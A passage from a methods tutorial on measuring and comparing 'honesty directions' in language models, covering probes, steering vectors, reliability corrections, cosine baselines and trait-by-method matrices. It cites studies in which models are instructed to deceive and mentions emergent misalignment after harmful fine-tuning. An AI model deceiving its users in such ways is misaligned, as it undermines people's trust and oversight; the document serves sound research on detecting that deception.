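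Where an activation shift is applied also affects which weight changes it can imitate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small weight changes with small activation shifts in the neural network inside each layer. A shift at the network's input can imitate changes to its first weights but not to its final weight matrix, while a shift at its output can account for both. Shifting the output of the whole layer also captures changes to attention. Trained shifts at that point came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over tasks and models. These shifts can vary with the activation, however, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector could replace fine-tuning. A fixed honesty vector derived from a weight change is at best an average of the fine-tuning's effects.

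### What counts as a method

| Method | Where the labels come from | What the researcher averages | Reading or steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prompts | The instruction given to the model, sometimes with a judge's check | Single tokens across pairs of prompts, or all tokens of a response and then all responses | Both; researchers often use one vector for the two purposes |
| Probes | Facts, or the instruction given to the model; contrast-consistent search needs only opposite answers | One token per statement, or all tokens of a response | Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis and contrast-consistent search: reading. Difference of means: suits steering, also used for reading |
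| Sparse autoencoders | None for training the features; a description, a contrast or labelled examples for choosing among them | Feature values over the tokens and examples in each group, if the choice is by contrast | Encoder: reading. Decoder: steering |
| Fine-tuning differences | The choice of fine-tuning examples | The change at matching tokens across many texts, or the rate of change across many inputs | Mainly steering; a projection can also serve as a score |

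The four methods overlap more than their names suggest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their deception probe on instructions and simple statements taken from Zou and colleagues, but used logistic regression instead of a principal component. The results are classed as a probe and a contrastive-prompt direction, though they differ mainly in the algorithm. Marks and Tegmark's probe also uses logistic regression, but its labels record whether a statement is true instead of which role the model was playing. An autoencoder feature chosen because its activation differs between Zou and colleagues' contrasting prompts would also depend on those prompts.

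Identifying a method therefore requires its data, labels and algorithm, not just a name such as "probe". For the standard probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study, the data are short factual statements, each placed after an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive. The labels record which instruction preceded each statement. The algorithm is logistic regression on the average activation at layer 20, excluding the last five tokens.

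## How to score and compare directions reliably

We can compare two honesty directions by the angle between the vectors or by how similarly they score the same responses. Either comparison can mislead if the vectors come from different layers, if one has the wrong sign, or if the extraction is so noisy that repeating it would give a different vector.

### What to fix before comparing

The angle between two directions is only meaningful if both come from the same layer of the same model. The layer also affects how well a direction works. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on held-out datasets. Between layers 18 and 32, the average AUROC fluctuated between 0.70 and 0.85. If researchers pick each method's best layer on the test data, a method tried on more layers has an unfair advantage,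 so they should choose layers on separate data. If two methods work best at different layers, we can still compare their scores, but not the angle between their directions.

It is safer to define token positions by their role, such as "the last token of the statement", than by counting from the end of the prompt. Chat models mark the start of their own turn with a few special tokens, and the number differs between models. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the third token from the end of a prompt is therefore a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

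Researchers should set a direction's sign using the training labels and then keep it fixed. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, so if researchers can flip the sign after seeing the test results, no direction can score worse than chance.

Scale matters whenever we compare the scores themselves. Doubling a vector's length doubles every score without changing any ranking. One solution is to set the average dishonest score to 0 and the average honest score to 1:

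calibrated score = (score − dishonest average) / (honest average − dishonest average)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first team's averages were 1.4 and 6.4, so the response that scored 3.6 has a calibrated score of 0.44. The second team's averages were 1 and 4, so the same response, which scored 2, gets 0.33. The other response gets 0.24 from the first team and 0.67 from the second. The teams still disagree about which response is more honest, but we can now see how much they disagree.

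Researchers sometimes divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe, as Natarajan and colleagues do. The probe's weights then apply to the rescaled coordinates, so we have to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before measuring the probe's angle to a direction from ordinary activations.

Finally, both directions should score the same test responses, which neither method should have used before. The correlation between the scores depends on the mix of responses. Suppose honest responses average 2 and dishonest ones −2 on both directions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the two scores are unrelated within each group. If the groups are the same size, the correlation over all responses is 0.80. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the groups, and it would be just as high if both directions measured something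 else that separates them, such as length. The correlation within each group, which is 0 here, is therefore worth reporting too.

### Estimating reliability

If we extracted a direction again with the same method, how similar would the scores be? Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability for any measurement that comes from a trained model. For an honesty score, each response has a target value, which is its average score over all the repetitions we might have run, and each repetition adds noise. Reliability is the share of the variance between responses that comes from the target values:

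reliability = variance of target values / (variance of target values + variance of noise)

If the target values have a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.8.

The cheapest way to estimate it is to split the extraction data in half, extract a direction from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores on the test responses. This gives the reliability of a direction from half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of an average over K repetitions:

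reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With K = 2, a correlation of 0.60 between halves becomes 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. The formula fits the difference of means well, because the vector from all the data is the average of the vectors from two equal halves, and its scores are the average of their scores. For logistic regression, the formula is only an approximation.

The two halves must not share examples, because overlap makes their vectors look more similar. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) extracted difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama 2 7B Chat. He compared a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples with vectors from smaller samples of the same pairs. For most behaviours, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.9. But if every pair contributes the same vector plus independent noise, a cosine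 of 0.9 with this overlap corresponds to only about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

Splitting the data also misses some sources of noise. Contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders start from random values, and fine-tuning usually goes through its examples in a random order, so researchers should repeat all three with new random seeds. If the model writes the responses, its word choices are random too. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) measures two of these sources separately for steering vectors in a Llama model. The steering effects had a standard deviation of at most 0.082 across seeds for extracting the vectors, and at most 0.081 across seeds for generating text. The direction of the effect stayed the same in all six conditions.

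Rewording the prompts is usually a harder test. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. On individual test questions, the correlations were much weaker and sometimes negative. Two vectors with similar average results can therefore disagree about single responses, which are what a lie detector has to judge.

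High reliability under one wording can also be an artefact of that wording. With instruction prompts that left out the answer, Braun needed only 10 pairs to get a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. The same instructions appear in every pair, so any effect specific to their phrasing appears in every difference. Splitting the data can't reveal this effect, because both halves contain it.

Some changes to a prompt change what is being measured. Li and Ni suggest averaging over a factor if its versions are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name them. Otherwise, they suggest reporting a separate result for each version. In their example, a Llama model beat a Qwen model by 3.8 percentage points on a science test when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal.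 They treat the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options as interchangeable. Estimates of question difficulty from a single combination of wording and order had a reliability of at most 0.65. By the formula above, averaging over four combinations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.88.

The instructions "pretend to be an honest person" and "act as someone honest" are plausibly interchangeable, but an instruction to bluff and one to tell a white lie are not. Natarajan and colleagues found that the instruction pair explains about 71 percent of the variance in probe performance, but this figure probably reflects differences in both wording and type of deception. They wrote 34 pairs that vary the phrasing of honesty and dishonesty, and another 23 that mostly target particular types of deception. The figure therefore doesn't measure only how unreliable a probe is under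 rewording. Li and Ni recommend reporting results separately when it is unclear whether two settings are interchangeable, because separating settings that agree only loses some statistical power.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Noise makes two scores look less related than they are. It adds to the variance of each score, but if it is independent, it adds nothing to what they have in common. The observed correlation is therefore the correlation between the target values multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities. Charles Spearman's correction of 1904 reverses this:

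corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Suppose a probe and a sparse autoencoder feature give honesty scores that correlate 0.40, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, so a moderate observed correlation can reflect a fairly strong relationship. But a correlation can still be weak after correction. The two measures of schoolchildren's honesty correlated 0.12, with reliabilities of 0.38 and 0.80, which gives a corrected value of only 0.22.

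The correction is biased if the errors in the two scores are correlated. Two methods that use the same 50 prompts will both pick up their peculiarities, which raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further. In a simulation by Li and Ni, errors that correlated 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate, and errors that correlated 0.6 added 0.29. Extracting each direction from a different half of the data avoids much of this bias, but the reliabilities must then also be calculated for directions extracted from half the data.

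When reliabilities are low, the correction can also produce impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1. Li and Ni compared two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier, within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. They estimated the reliabilities from only two training runs, and some estimates were close to zero or negative. The corrected correlation was impossible in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000 in absolute value. They prove that under broad conditions the expected squared error of the correction is infinite, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

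*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares personality questionnaires in people and models, limits corrected correlations to between −1 and 1, but values within that range can still be inaccurate. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this method gave a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction. Li and Ni's own rule corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, so it tends to correct too little. In the same simulation, it left the correlation uncorrected 87 percent of the time. With 500 units, it reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. A study of honesty directions should therefore use several hundred test responses and report both the uncorrected and corrected correlations.

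The questionnaire study corrects only the human data, on the grounds that a single model has no equivalent of the measurement error between people. But researchers can extract honesty directions again, so an equivalent does exist for them.

### When a cosine is above chance

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. To see why, rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of all its d coordinates add up to 1, so on average each square is 1/d. The cosine between random directions therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

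1 / √d

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine can therefore be statistically significant but too small to matter. For example, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations above chance, but the directions are still 87 degrees apart.

Random directions are also too easy a baseline to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 8,192-dimensional activations in its truth datasets have fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Noise in a difference of means concentrates in the same dimensions. If two directions fell at random within 100 dimensions, their cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.011 in all 8,192 dimensions, and a cosine of 0.15 would be unremarkable.

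A better baseline is to shuffle the honest and dishonest labels, extract directions again with the same two methods, and see how large the cosines between them get. Shuffling doesn't show how much of the methods' similarity comes from something other than honesty, such as prompt format. To measure that, researchers need to extract directions for unrelated traits with the same prompts and algorithms.

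Noise can also make a cosine too low. In Scherbakov and colleagues' experiments, two directions for the same pair of opposites had a cosine of about 0.4 when each came from 8 stories per side. Two methods with this much independent noise would produce directions with a cosine of about 0.4 even if both were estimating the same direction.

### Mahalanobis cosine

The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions equally, although some hardly affect the scores. The Mahalanobis cosine gives more weight to dimensions along which the data vary more. For directions a and b, Ying and colleagues define it as

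aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated, this is the ordinary cosine.

The score of an activation x on direction a is a·x. Over test data with covariance Σ, the scores on a have variance aᵀΣa, the scores on b have variance bᵀΣb, and the covariance between the two sets of scores is aᵀΣb. The Mahalanobis cosine with Σ is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it equals the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test data.

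Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two methods give the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.80

so the directions look almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The scores agree well because both directions weight the first coordinate equally, and that coordinate accounts for most of the variation. For example, an activation of (10, 1) scores 13 on the first direction and 7 on the second, while (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13.

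This result holds only for test data like these. If the variances were 1 and 100, the Mahalanobis cosine of the same two directions would be −899/901, almost −1. Two honesty directions can therefore agree on one set of conversations and disagree on another, so anyone reporting their agreement should say which data they used.

Two directions that give similar scores may still steer the model differently. Adding (1, 3) to an activation raises its second coordinate and adding (1, −3) lowers it, so the model may respond very differently. The ordinary cosine is more informative about whether two vectors push activations the same way, but only a steering experiment can show how they affect the model's behavior.

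Ying and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis cosine explains how well a probe works outside its training domain. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using datasets that covered different kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one where the probe transferred almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) and one where it reached only 0.60. It was better at ranking the pairs than at predicting their AUROC values, but its squared rank correlation with AUROC was still only 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine.

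The same gap appeared in simulations with five data distributions, where R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because a probe trained on the test domain separates that domain's true and false statements almost perfectly. Its scores are nearly a substitute for the labels, so another probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also separate the statements. Calculating the measure requires a probe for the test domain, and a researcher who has the labels to train one could measure the AUROC directly. But the result is strong evidence that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor indicator of whether they detect the same thing.

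### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare two conditions, such as two prompts or a model before and after fine-tuning, researchers can apply one frozen probe to both or train a new probe in each. If they train new probes, a difference in the results may come from the model's activations or from the probes.

Jayabahu shows how large the second effect can be. In a simple game, the prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an instruction to deceive rivals. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from conversations with allies, where it always matches the answer the game calls for, and tested them on conversations with rivals. He wrote 15 versions of the instruction and compared 14 of them with the remaining one, keeping the model's weights the same throughout.

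When Jayabahu applied the frozen probe from the reference version to all 14 versions, the AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. With a new probe for each version, it ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be mistaken for evidence that some instructions make the model reverse its representation of truth. For one version, ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

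Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread. Among pairs of versions with nearly equal rates of deception, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 for the new probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe. The experiment covers one game with one-character answers, and Jayabahu didn't test whether another reference version would have given an equally stable probe.

A frozen probe can fail too. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes from the simpler game, applied to a Gemma model, fell to an AUROC of 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Using both kinds of probe gives more information than either alone:

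| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The original direction still separates the cases |
| works | fails | The new training data didn't determine the right direction |
| fails | works | The information is still there, but the original direction no longer reads it |
| fails | fails | The information may be gone, or neither training set was adequate |

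Sturgeon and colleagues used both kinds of probe to study models fine-tuned to play historical figures such as Darwin. They trained one truth probe on the original model and another on each of 30 fine-tuned models, and scored 14,400 statements with every combination. The average raw scores were:

| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

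With the original probe, fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.35. Scoring each model with its own probe would have given a drop of 0.72. But the two probes' directions were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.97, and their scores for the Darwin model had a rank correlation of 0.99. Most of the difference was a shift of the whole scale, which calibration removes.

Other kinds of fine-tuning do move the direction. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. After such training, the cosine similarity between the original and refitted truth probes fell to about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used refitted probes for their main results and calibrated each one so that its scores averaged 0 on false statements and 1 on true ones. They also checked that the original probe led to the same conclusion.

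Directions are harder to compare between unrelated models, because a frozen direction from one has no meaning in another. Even two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, can represent the same information in different coordinates. When Li and Ni compared such copies of an image classifier, the values of a given coordinate had a reliability of 0.003. After they aligned the copies with a rotation fitted on half of the images, the reliability on the other half was 0.813.

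A simpler way to compare two language models is to extract a direction in each and correlate the two directions' scores on the same texts. A difference in AUROC between the models could still come from the probes, as it did between Jayabahu's prompts. Researchers can check this by repeating the extraction with several prompt wordings in each model and testing whether AUROC varies more between models than between wordings.

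## How to build and read a trait-by-method matrix

A correlation of 0.5 between honesty scores from two methods is hard to interpret on its own. If the same scores correlate only 0.1 with measures of confidence and positive sentiment, the two methods share something fairly specific to honesty. If those correlations are 0.6, the methods probably share something much broader, such as a generally pleasant tone. Campbell and Fiske's matrix puts all these correlations in one table.

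### Laying out the matrix

For example, three traits (honesty, confidence and positive sentiment) and three methods (contrastive prompts, a probe and a sparse autoencoder) give nine directions, one for each combination of trait and method. For confidence, a researcher could prompt the model to sound certain or hesitant, train the probe on answers that readers have labelled confident or hesitant, and use the autoencoder features that differ most between confident and hesitant passages.

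Within a method, everything except the trait should stay the same, including the layer, the tokens and the algorithm. Different methods should have as little in common as possible, so researchers shouldn't train the probe on activations from the contrastive prompts.

We then score the same new responses with all nine directions and correlate the scores for every pair of directions. The responses need to combine the traits in different ways, for example honest but hesitant, or dishonest but gloomy. If every dishonest response is also hesitant, the matrix can't separate dishonesty from hesitancy.

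This matrix contains invented numbers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts: honesty | (0.74) | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Prompts: confidence | 0.40 | (0.74) | | | | | | | |
| 3. Prompts: sentiment | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.74) | | | | | | |
| 4. Probe: honesty | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0.74) | | | | | |
| 5. Probe: confidence | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.40 | (0.74) | | | | |
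| 6. Probe: sentiment | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.74) | | | |
| 7. SAE: honesty | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0.74) | | |
| 8. SAE: confidence | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.40 | (0.74) | |
| 9. SAE: sentiment | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.49** | 0.40 | 0.40 | (0.74) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold numbers compare the same trait across different methods. Campbell and Fiske call them validity diagonals because they run diagonally through each block that compares two methods. The 0.40s compare different traits measured by the same method ("heterotrait-monomethod" cells), and the 0.15s compare different traits measured by different methods ("heterotrait-heteromethod" cells).

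### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria, which come to this for honesty:

1. Honesty scores from different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. An honesty score should correlate more with another method's honesty score than with that method's confidence or sentiment score.
3. It should also correlate more with another method's honesty score than with its own method's confidence or sentiment score.
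4. The traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever methods we compare. If honesty is closer to confidence than to sentiment according to the prompts, it should be so according to the probe too.

The first criterion tests convergent validity and the other three test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought that measures of individual differences typically fail the third. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals, for example, hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel. But the wheel's measures of hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as high as their reliabilities (0.83 and 0.92), because the wheel mostly measured how much an animal ran.

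### Two invented cases

The numbers in the matrix come from a simple model of what goes into a score:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

The trait, the method and the score each have a variance of 1, so the trait accounts for a share a² of the score's variance and the method for b². Suppose any two traits correlate 0.3 and the methods are independent of each other. The correlations are then

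same trait, different method: a²

different trait, same method: 0.3 × a² + b²

both different: 0.3 × a²

In the matrix above, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5. A second invented case swaps the two, so that each score reflects its method more than its trait:

| | Mostly trait (a = 0.7, b = 0.5) | Mostly method (a = 0.5, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Same trait, different method | 0.49 | 0.25 |
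| Different trait, same method | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Both different | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The reliability is a² + b² in both cases, because repeating the same method reproduces both the trait's and the method's parts of the score. A researcher who checked only reliability would rate the two sets of directions equally. In the second case, a researcher who studied only honesty would find a correlation of 0.25 between methods and might report modest support. The full matrix shows that a probe's honesty score correlates 0.57 with the same probe's confidence score, so the second case fails the third criterion. Correcting for unreliability would divide all these correlations by 0.74 and leave the conclusion unchanged. The fourth criterion adds no information here, because all pairs of traits correlate equally and there is no pattern to compare.

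A matrix can also fail the third criterion because the traits are closely related. If honesty and confidence correlated 0.6 in the first case, their scores from the same method would correlate 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.54, more than the 0.49 between two methods' honesty scores. We can isolate the method's contribution by comparing the correlation between the two traits within a method and across methods. Honesty and confidence would correlate 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.29 across methods, and the difference of 0.25 is b².

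Studies of raters face the same ambiguity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines whether 12 language models' general impressions of an essay affect all the grades they give it for different qualities. The raw correlations between a judge's grades for different qualities were 0.48 to 0.79, but the study attributes most of this to students who really are good or bad at several things. A residual measure of the general impression's effect averaged only 0.26 across the judges, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49.

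### Splitting scores into trait, method and error

Since the 1970s, psychologists have often fitted the model above to real matrices instead of inspecting the correlations by eye. In the standard version, each score has its own trait loading (a) and method loading (b), the traits may correlate with each other, and so may the methods. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed correlations. These values would let us calculate what share of each honesty score comes from honesty, from the method and from noise.

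As Kenny (2012) explains in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*, the data cannot determine the values in the standard model when the loadings on each factor are equal, and real data often come close to this. The problem arises even though a matrix with three traits and three methods has 36 correlations and the model has only 24 values to estimate.

The first invented case shows why. Its 36 correlations take only three different values, but if we don't assume that the methods are independent, there are four unknowns: the trait loading, the method loading, the correlation between traits and the correlation between methods. Many combinations fit perfectly, including these:

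| | Trait loading | Method loading | Correlation between traits | Correlation between methods | Share due to trait | Share due to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values used above | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 49% | 25% |
| An alternative | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 34% | 40% |

Both rows produce correlations of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.15 and a reliability of 0.74, but the scores reflect mainly the trait in the first row and mainly the method in the second. The 0.15s could come from related traits or from related methods, and we can't tell which from the matrix. Campbell and Fiske recognized this problem and concluded that researchers can perhaps hope only for "relative validity", meaning evidence that scores for the same trait have something in common beyond what their methods share.

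The estimation often fails to converge, or it returns an impossible value, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the standard model to 255 matrices from a survey that followed teenage boys over several years, and to 180 simulated ones. The model gave a proper solution for 24 percent of the real matrices and 22 percent of the simulated ones. Proper solutions were least common for small matrices with small samples.

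A good fit is weak evidence that a model has separated traits from methods. In Kenny's example, supervisors, subordinates and the managers themselves rated managers on three skills. The standard model fits these data well, but several trait loadings are weak and one is negative. Even a proper solution can mislead, because a "method" factor may contain part of the trait. Marsh found this for at least some models in each of three studies.

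The most common alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, has no method factors and instead allows the errors of scores from the same method to correlate. Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions from it for 99 percent of the real matrices and 96 percent of the simulated ones, and its estimates were closer to the true values in the simulations. But the model assumes that different methods are unrelated, so it would return a trait share of 49 percent for the invented matrix even if the second row of the table above were true. This assumption would overstate the validity of honesty directions whenever two methods share prompts or labels.

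We can also choose one method as a reference. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as randomly chosen students who rate a professor, from structurally different ones, such as a person's own report and a parent's. Ten rewordings of an instruction are interchangeable, while a probe and an autoencoder are structurally different. For structurally different methods, they recommend a model that defines the trait as the reference method measures it and gives every other method a factor for its departures from the reference. If we chose the probe as the reference, we would learn how far the other methods agree with it, but we would be assuming that the probe measures honesty. In their simulations, giving every method its own factor made unstable results more common when the methods were structurally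 different, and the usual measures of fit often failed to show that the model was wrong.

Other proposals keep the standard model and add information. *Augmenting the Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data* (2016) reports that systematically enlarging the matrix can make the standard model identifiable even with equal loadings. *Bayesian Versus Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Multitrait–Multimethod Confirmatory Factor Models* reports that priors that only exclude impossible values produce admissible solutions. When several solutions fit equally well, however, the result depends partly on the prior. Kenny also describes a multiplicative model, in which a correlation is the similarity of the traits times the similarity of the methods, but he considers it hard to interpret and says the additive version appears to work better.

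The approach in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) may be the most practical choice for honesty directions. They measure most combinations of trait and method with several questions, use these to remove measurement error from the correlations, and then test each of the original criteria as a difference between average correlations, without splitting scores into trait and method parts. Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-graders on five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, with five school subjects as the methods. Correlations between measures of the same trait in different subjects averaged 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. For honesty directions, vectors extracted from separate batches of data could replace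 the several questions.

Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods symmetrically. Self-concept in mathematics correlated 0.51 with self-concept in physics and 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The 0.16 difference is evidence for self-concept as a trait and equally against mathematics as a domain. Similarly, if directions found with role-play instructions resemble each other whatever the trait, a researcher interested in role-play would treat that resemblance as a finding.

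### What counts as one observation

We can correlate scores over tokens, responses, prompts or models, and the choice determines what the correlation measures. A correlation over tokens shows whether two directions give high scores to the same words. A correlation over responses shows whether they score the same answers as more honest, and one over prompts shows whether they give low honesty scores in the same situations. A correlation over models shows whether they rank the models similarly. Correlating over responses is the natural choice for a lie detector that judges individual answers.

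Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, however, and treating them as independent makes the results look too precise. Suppose a study collects 20 responses to each of 50 prompts, and on both of two honesty scores, responses to the same prompt correlate 0.5. If the two scores are really unrelated, the correlation between them varies by chance about as much as it would with

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 174

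independent responses. The 95 percent margin of error is about ±0.15, while the usual formula for 1,000 responses gives ±0.06. A gap like the one between 0.49 and 0.40, which decides the third criterion in the invented matrix, could then easily be noise. Counting tokens is worse. If each response has 200 tokens, the study has 200,000 of them but still only 50 prompts.

Researchers can get a more realistic margin of error by resampling whole prompts. They draw 50 prompts at random with replacement, keep all the responses to each, recalculate the matrix and repeat this a few thousand times. Responses may also be grouped in other ways, such as by topic or judge. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes models that can handle several overlapping groupings at once.

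The number of models is usually the main limit on precision. Contreras (2026) collected 258,097 questionnaire answers for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, but weighted the repeated runs so that each of the 25 models counted once. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.70).

Pooling groups that differ overall can change the correlations. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, correlates yes-or-no judgements of whether each symptom can be assessed, with nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. The same-trait, different-method correlations averaged 0.74, and the different-trait, same-method ones averaged 0.31. After subtracting each participant's average, these fell to 0.62 and −0.07. Part of the second drop is automatic, because scores with their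 average removed must add up to zero. But the original 0.31 probably also reflected some participants being easier to assess than others on all symptoms. The two averages were 0.84 and 0.51 for the Chinese data, compared with 0.55 and 0.05 for the English data.

### Agreement from a shared label

Honest and dishonest responses are also groups that differ overall, which is why two scores that were unrelated within each class could correlate 0.80 in an earlier example. The classes there were four standard deviations apart, but a smaller separation also has a large effect. Suppose the honest average is only two standard deviations above the dishonest one on both scores. With equally large classes, the class averages lie at +1 and −1 on both scores, so the classes contribute a variance of 1 to each score and a covariance of 1 between them. The spread within the classes adds another 1 to each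 variance and nothing to the covariance. The overall correlation is therefore

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

For a separation of d standard deviations, it is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4):

| Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC of each score | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

If scores are roughly normal, any two detectors that accurately separate honest from dishonest responses will correlate strongly on those responses. The correlation is weaker when the classes are unequal in size. With a separation of two standard deviations, it is 0.26 if only 10 percent of the responses are dishonest, compared with 0.50 when half are.

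This effect can even produce a matrix that looks perfect. Imagine a test set that includes every combination of honest or dishonest, confident or hesitant, and positive or negative responses in equal numbers. If each of the nine directions separates the two classes of its own trait by two standard deviations, and the directions are otherwise uncorrelated, every same-trait correlation is 0.5 and every other correlation is 0. The matrix passes the first three criteria, but the methods may still measure different things. For example, if the model was instructed to act honestly or dishonestly, one method might detect the role-play while another detects shorter answers. If the dishonest responses in a different test set were also more hesitant, the honesty and confidence scores would correlate for the same reason, and sound directions could fail the criteria.

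Researchers should therefore also report a within-class matrix, calculated by subtracting each class's average from its scores and recalculating the correlations. If two honesty scores still correlate, the methods tend to score the same lies as more dishonest than others. The class label can't explain that agreement, although a confound such as length still could. A within-class correlation near zero is harder to interpret. The methods may be measuring different things that happen to separate the classes, or honesty may not vary within the classes, leaving only noise.

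Labels from a judge model can cause a subtler version of the same problem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets from surface form alone, including 67 percent of the human votes in one popular benchmark. If researchers use the same labels to train a probe and to select autoencoder features, both methods can learn the surface cues, and their agreement will look like convergent validity.

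### Matrices of what models write

Recent studies have built such matrices from language models' outputs. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to play 75 fictional characters and public figures. They measured six aspects of personality, such as respectfulness and creative imagination, using three methods: a questionnaire, choices among fixed actions in 30 everyday situations, and free-form answers that a judge model scored. They also varied how much background information the models had about each persona, and built a separate matrix for each of the 20 combinations of model and background information.

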